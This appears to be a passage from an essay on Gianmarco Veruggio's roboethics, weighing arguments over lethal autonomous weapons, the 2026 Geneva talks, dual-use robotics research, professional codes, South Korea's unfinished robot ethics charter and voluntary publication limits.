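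Soldiers commit crimes partly because they are afraid, angry or grieving, and a robot feels none of these emotions. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. In a mixed team it could record what everyone does and report violations, and its presence alone might make soldiers behave better. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a program that restricts the robot to actions that its moral rules permit. He requires only that the robot behave better than the soldier it replaces.

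Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, also count the lack of emotions among the advantages of military robots. Bekey and Abney have both written with Veruggio, so this view does not come from his opponents. The Roadmap had listed the same benefit.

Veruggio could reply that Arkin describes robot ethics, and that built-in rules can restrain a robot without licensing it to kill. If a governor can recognise an unlawful shot, it can block that shot even after a human has ordered it. The robot would then need a person's consent to fire but could hold fire by itself. This would keep much of what Arkin wants but wouldn't satisfy him completely, because he also expects future weapons to be too fast and numerous for humans to direct, and an army that waits for consent may lose to one that doesn't.

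A governor's owner also chooses its rules. Balistreri reports the critics' point that soldiers' emotions protect civilians too, as when troops rebel against an order to fire on their own unarmed citizens. A government planning a massacre could leave the governor out of its robots, which would then carry out the order.

Veruggio's 2005 warning provides another reply to Arkin, who compares robots and soldiers within a given war. Robots may also change how many wars there are. If they halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments started three wars instead of one, more civilians would die.

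The hardest case for Veruggio remains. Suppose that soldiers at a set of checkpoints wrongly kill ten civilians a year, that robots would kill four, and that nothing else changes. His moral rule still forbids the robots, so if he keeps it, he has to accept six more deaths a year. He never discusses such a case. He could reply that nobody has shown that robots would kill fewer civilians, which was certainly true in 2010. But that reply depends on the state of the technology, and his principle was supposed to hold for machines of any sophistication.

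### Balistreri's case that nothing essential changes

Balistreri, a philosopher in Turin, shares a premise with Veruggio but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that killer robots are mere tools, no different in substance from firearms. People just pull the trigger earlier, in the laboratory, when they write the instructions that determine when the machine will fire. If he is right, a robot's "license to kill" is only a figure of speech, because humans have already made the decision.

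This is a difficulty for Veruggio, who insists that robots carry out other people's choices. He can answer that the engineers chose only a description of a kind of target, months or years before anyone knew who would match it, and that nobody then judged whether the person who did match it should die. If the robot learns, even the description may have changed in the meantime.

Balistreri responds, borrowing from Sparrow, that an officer who launches a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom it will kill, and that a mine kills whoever steps on it. But the officer picks a place and a time and can find out what is there, so the missile is a poor parallel. The mine is a good parallel, but it supports Veruggio's position, because most countries have banned anti-personnel mines.

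Balistreri also denies that killing from a distance is disrespectful in itself. He imagines a man alone in an isolated house who sees on a monitor that someone is coming to murder him. The man can release a gas that kills the attacker painlessly within seconds, or wait and use a flamethrower face to face. The gas is plainly better. Veruggio can agree, because his rule requires only that a human decide who dies, and in this example a human does.

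Balistreri thinks that someone will always be answerable for what military robots do, usually the commanders who ordered them into use, because the machines' capabilities will be known once they exist. This assumes that there is no window of unpredictability of the kind Veruggio describes, and therefore no responsibility gap. Balistreri is more cautious about reliability, which he calls the central issue. He considers it wrong to use these weapons in populated areas until they can tell civilians from enemy forces, but he sees no reason in principle to stop developing them. If they turn out badly, he argues, states can ban them later, as they did with chemical weapons, landmines and cluster bombs. But states banned those weapons only after they had killed a great many people, and Veruggio founded roboethics so that robotics could address its dangers before they caused such harm.

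### The negotiations in late 2026

The international debate that Veruggio asked for has gone on for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The *Mondo Digitale* article reported on a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, held in Geneva in April 2015. Fruet (2026) writes in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva again in the autumn of 2026, and a range of arms issues in New York.

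The treaty's review conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A few days earlier, Travers (2026) had asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Russia held up the proceedings at the start in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

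That wasn't enough, because the conference works by consensus. Ziegler (2026) writes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 states parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They agreed instead that a group of experts will keep drafting rules until 2028. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the experts will also recommend whether those rules should be legally binding.

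A new protocol to this convention would be the closest equivalent to Veruggio's "R" chapter. The convention also fits the chapter better than the treaties he named in 2010, since the *Mondo Digitale* article classes armed drones as conventional weapons. The conference didn't start negotiations on such a protocol. If the experts produce a non-binding text in 2028, it will resemble the guidelines he wanted in 2010 more than the refusal he called for in 2015. For now, the convention has no protocol that prevents a government from granting the license on its own, which he had said no nation should do.

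This might not surprise Veruggio. In *Mondo Digitale*, he and Operto wrote that it would be naive to expect governments to heed appeals against "intelligent weapons" that they were building, and that no nation would ever ban a technology that might give it military superiority. The 98 states are some evidence against this sweeping prediction, but less than they seem, because a country that isn't developing these weapons gives up little by supporting a ban. The chemical weapons treaty, one of those to which Veruggio wanted to add his chapter, is better evidence, because major powers with large stocks of the weapons agreed to destroy them.

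## Dual-use research, codes of conduct and work with ethicists

A roboticist may have helped to build an army's weapons without ever having worked for it. In his 2015 talk, Veruggio illustrated this by listing the uses of drones. Civil users employ them for land surveying, news reporting and deliveries. Security services use them for surveillance and communication, and armies use them for reconnaissance, attack and jamming. His last group, "unconventional" uses, covered espionage, crime and terrorism.

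The technology hardly has to change between these uses. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, who works at a peace research institute in Stockholm, give examples from recent wars in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with Betaflight, free flight-control software that hobbyists use for racing. The Islamic State has adapted commercial drones and open-source software for attacks in the Middle East. Righetti and Boulanin add that military use isn't always misuse. Some Betaflight developers may be glad that their software helps Ukraine, but they can't stop Russian manufacturers from downloading the same files.

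In the Veruggio and Operto interview, Veruggio recommends policies to make people across Europe aware of dual use, along with technically informed education. He also wants consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. In the 2006 Roadmap, Veruggio and his contributors listed dual use among the problems of outdoor robots, such as autonomous tractors and underwater machines. They feared that people would convert these robots for war, terrorism or pollution. Their only advice to roboticists at that point was to monitor the impact of their technologies.

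These measures all involve monitoring and discussion. In the Roadmap, the interview and the slides, Veruggio never asks researchers to refuse military work or funding. He offers no advice to a roboticist who agrees that no robot should have a license to kill but is offered money for doctoral students by an arms company. One reason may be that in the interview he classes dual use as a technological issue, to be handled by EU export controls, and treats the decision to kill as the ethical issue. But whether to take the money is also an ethical decision, and the researcher makes it years before anyone fires a weapon.

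### The argument against abstention

Veruggio demands that his colleagues take part in deciding where robotics goes, because abstention "ends up favoring the strongest". As examples of the money behind the field, he cites 40 billion yen from Japan's industry ministry for humanoid robots and 160 billion dollars for Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme. Funding on this scale will influence the direction of robotics whether or not roboticists discuss it. He quotes the French roboticist Philippe Coiffet, who told the Sanremo symposium that robotics could develop in line with a humanist vision, but not through the market alone.

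Veruggio's choice of multinational corporations as the strongest force doesn't fit his own figures, since both sums are public money and the larger was for an army. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009 over doubts about its cost and its vehicles. The cancellation supports his claim that politics steers robotics, but roboticists' ethics played no visible part in it.

He also shows only that silence has consequences, not that speaking up has better ones. A roboticist who joins a company's ethics panel may get a dangerous feature removed, or she may just make the company look careful.

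Veruggio's argument against abstention need not be a reason to accept military contracts, because a designer who publicly explains why she refuses one has joined the debate. If she refuses without saying anything, another laboratory will probably take the contract. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, whom the Roadmap cites as a founder of the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, left the Manhattan Project in 1944. The Americans built the bomb without him, but he spent the following decades working with scientists on both sides of the Cold War to control such weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Veruggio could have recommended public refusal without giving up any of his argument.

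### What engineers and ethicists owe each other

Veruggio wants engineers to work on the ethics with philosophers, lawyers and other scholars, as equals. Operto suspects that an old sense of inferiority stops some engineers from seeing anything universal in their work. She quotes the historian Paolo Rossi on Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Callicles says that nobody would let his daughter marry a builder of machines.

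In return, Veruggio expects people outside robotics to keep up with what robots can do and what scientists can reasonably predict. He compares this task to that of the 18th-century scientists who had to separate electromagnetism from magic. He says most people know robots from films and so fear that robots will rebel. A lawyer who shares that fear may write rules against rebellion without knowing about flight-control software.

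The ETHICBOTS method, which Veruggio applied to the home assistant, gives the two sides a procedure that starts with a technical analysis and then brings in shared values and existing rules. Tamburrini, Capurro and their colleagues also applied it to surgical, cleaning, military and learning robots. They identified the rights at stake from texts such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Suppose a university laboratory writes software that lets a drone use its camera to follow rows of vines when it loses the satellite signal. The engineers on a panel reviewing the software would test how often the drone gets lost, the ethicists would ask about the privacy of people in the next field, and the lawyers would look up the rules on flying. Veruggio's slides list several Italian rules, with penalties including one to five years in prison for a pilot without the right qualification and a fine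 of up to €113,338 for flying without insurance. All the penalties he lists apply to the people who fly the drone, not to its designers. The panel could approve the software without noticing that it would also guide an attack drone when its satellite signal is jammed.

The panel could miss dual use because the technical analysis is about whether the robot will do what it should, while dual use is a problem with robots that work perfectly well for somebody else. The panel would also have to ask who else might want the software and how much they would need to change it.

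### Oaths, codes and laws

A panel can only advise, so the Roadmap's contributors compared the forms in which professions and states lay down rules. They took their list from a report that Kathinka Evers wrote for the European Commission. Its main forms differ in whom they bind:

| Instrument | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Oath or pledge | A "Hippocratic Oath" for scientists that Student Pugwash USA wrote and thousands of students signed | The person who takes it |
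| Code or guideline | An engineering association's rules of conduct | Members of the body that adopts it |
| Declaration | A UN declaration, or a professional federation's statement on research with primates | States that accept it, or the federation's members (morally) |
| Convention | The European convention on human rights and biomedicine of 1997 | States that ratify it |
| Law | A national statute | Everyone under that government |

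An engineer can take an oath immediately, whereas governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. But her oath does not bind engineers at other laboratories.

The contributors thought that no code would work without some supporting conditions. People need honesty, open procedures and the freedom to choose according to their values. Institutions should regularly review how they apply the rules, consult ethics committees, promote public debate, define how they manage risk and compare their practice with that of other countries. For dual use, the freedom to choose probably matters most. A doctoral student whose visa depends on her supervisor can't easily leave a project when the defence ministry joins it, whatever pledge she has signed.

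They also warned that because ethical guidelines are collective, they can threaten an individual's moral autonomy. If a code banned all military work, an engineer who believed she ought to help a country under invasion would have to break the code or act against her conscience. Under a permissive code, a colleague with doubts may stop thinking about them once he knows the work is allowed.

The contributors wanted codes to include guidance on reconciling principles that clash. They quote rules from the American Council of Engineering Companies that show how hard this is. Engineers must hold the safety of the public paramount, and they must also act as faithful agents for each client. Even putting the public first may not settle a conflict, because a weapon that protects the public in one country may endanger it in another.

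How the contributors were chosen helps explain why they wouldn't issue a declaration of principles themselves. The organisers looked for people who had taken part in earlier events on the subject and were interested in applied ethics. Such a group could hardly speak for roboticists in general, some of whom, as Cerqui had found, took no interest in ethics. The contributors wanted parliaments, industry, professional bodies and the media to help build the Roadmap further. They did ask roboticists to promote the spirit of the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration of 2004. The declaration looks forward to robots that help create "a safe and peaceful society", which is broad enough that an arms manufacturer could sign it without changing anything it does.

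### South Korea's robot ethics charter

South Korea's government tried to go further with a Robot Ethics Charter. Lovgren (2007) reported in *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans*, for National Geographic News, that a task force of five, including futurists and a science-fiction writer, had been drafting it since November 2006. The task force planned standards for users and manufacturers, and ethical guidelines to program into robots. The charter would also deal with addiction to robots, data protection and the identification and traceability of machines, all of which the Roadmap had covered the year before.

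Veruggio told Lovgren that robotics could help solve many problems, and that facing the social and ethical problems it raised was "the specific responsibility of the scientists who work in this field". He mentioned biorobotics, military robots and robots in children's rooms. In the quoted remarks, he neither praised nor criticised the charter, but he gave the responsibility to scientists, whereas a ministry was running the Korean project. Mark Tilden, who designed the toy robot RoboSapien, was blunter, saying that giving robots morals was "like teaching an ant to yodel". His objection applies only to the guidelines for robots, and the rules for users and manufacturers could have gone ahead without them.

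By 2010 Veruggio was more complimentary, saying in the interview that Japan and South Korea handled such issues more smoothly and pragmatically than Europe and America, because their societies trusted technology. He saw drawbacks in this approach, but thought it might encourage Western experts to take a "more normative position".

South Korea still has no charter. Parliament passed an act on intelligent robots in March 2008 that called for one, and the version of the act published by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) still contains an article on enacting the charter. On 27 November 2026 Kim Jun, a team leader at the Korean institute that promotes the robot industry, said the work had only reached the discussion of a draft, according to 이 (2026) in *로봇·피지컬 AI 입법 속도 내는데…안전·책임 기준 '제각각'*.

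The Korean software policy institute SPRi blames the failure on a government-dominated process, a tendency to disregard experts, and poor cooperation between engineers, social scientists and policymakers. If that is right, the project lacked the kind of collaboration that Veruggio recommends. This is only one case, though, and the Roadmap involved plenty of collaboration but isn't binding, so collaboration doesn't guarantee a binding result.

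Public trust in robots also looks weaker than Veruggio supposed. Kim said that residents complain even about outdoor robots that are safety-certified and insured. Nobody has settled whether a person or a robot should get into a crowded lift first. Members of parliament have introduced five bills on robots since June 2026, which three ministries would administer. Kim thinks that no single law could solve every problem. South Korea announced ethical principles for artificial intelligence in August, but in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026), experts said that the principles had no legal force and no specific standards for applying them.

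### The IEEE, export law and research money

Veruggio had more success with the IEEE, an international association of engineers. In 2004 its robotics society set up a technical committee on roboethics, which he later co-chaired. The committee held a workshop at the society's main conference in 2005. He chaired another there in 2007, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gianmarco Veruggio*. In 2021 the IEEE published a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during design (IEEE 7000) and shared definitions for ethically driven robots (IEEE 7007). Both are voluntary, and neither deals specifically with dual use.

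Robotics has a poor record on dual use. Righetti and Boulanin found in January 2026 that the field had no specific regulation for dual-use research and little guidance. Two preprint servers for biology and medicine screen manuscripts for dangers to health and security, but roboticists can post papers and software without such a check. Most technical universities don't teach about the problem. Veruggio had been asking for awareness since 2006, so these gaps are fairly strong evidence that his programme hasn't reached most of the profession. Awareness is also more necessary in robotics than in nuclear research in one respect, because few people can make a nuclear weapon, while a motivated individual can build a mobile weapon from open designs and commercially available parts.

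The 2009 regulation that Veruggio cites required exporters to get a licence for listed civilian goods and technologies with military uses. The EU replaced it in 2021 and added controls on surveillance technology. The list includes drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more. But the controls on technology don't apply to basic scientific research or to information already in the public domain. The vineyard laboratory would need a licence to sell a long-range drone outside the EU, but once the laboratory's navigation software is free online, anyone abroad can use it without a licence.

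Public research money may also become less civilian. The EU confined its Horizon Europe research programme, which began in 2021, to civil applications. In 2025, governments and universities debated whether its successor should also fund dual-use research. If it does, roboticists who apply for EU grants because the funding is civilian will lose an easy way to avoid military work. But a funder that openly accepts military uses could insist on a serious assessment of them.

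### Whether voluntary rules can work

Righetti and Boulanin propose four practices. They want universities to teach dual-use risk within core robotics courses, so that students don't see it as a separate subject. Funders, journals and professional societies would encourage risk assessments and could sometimes require them. The profession would screen high-risk papers and restrict access to high-risk code. It would also agree on which uses of robots to rule out.

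They suggest that each assessment score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. The vineyard software might get 3 for severity and, if the laboratory has tested and documented it well, 3 for likelihood. The result, 9, is the highest possible score and calls for drastic measures. The laboratory could publish the paper without the code, or give the code only to people who identify themselves and state what they want it for. A theoretical paper on the same method might get 1 for likelihood, for a total of 3. The scores depend on judgement, and researchers who want to publish have a reason to keep them low. Righetti and Boulanin therefore recommend including people with different views, much as Veruggio did with his consensus conferences.

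Veruggio had already asked for education and monitoring, but he never proposed limits on publication. Like him, Righetti and Boulanin worry about the future of their own field, and they want roboticists to act before a public backlash or badly designed regulation harms open science.

Critics of such proposals object that voluntary rules have no force. Righetti and Boulanin partly agree, conceding that self-imposed red lines might not provide a strong enough legal basis to hold violators to account. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, forbids customers to arm its general-purpose models and has joined other manufacturers in calling for regulation. But terrorists and armies that badly need the robots will ignore its terms of use.

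The objection is weaker against rules for researchers, because these apply before release, when researchers can still withhold their software. Journals and funders can also make following a voluntary rule a condition of publication or funding, and few researchers can do without either. Even after a sale, a company can stop software updates or sue a customer who breaks its terms. A legal mandate doesn't guarantee results either, since South Korea's parliament called for a charter 18 years ago and there still isn't one.

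A harder problem is that a laboratory that withholds its software achieves little and loses the credit if another publishes an equivalent a month later. Limits on publication therefore have to be collective, which raises again the concern in the Roadmap about individual conscience. A reasonable compromise would be a code that restricts the most dangerous material for everyone, but leaves each engineer free to decide whether to work for an army and protects her job if she refuses. Veruggio never asked for such job protection, although he and his contributors required any code to leave people free to act on their values.
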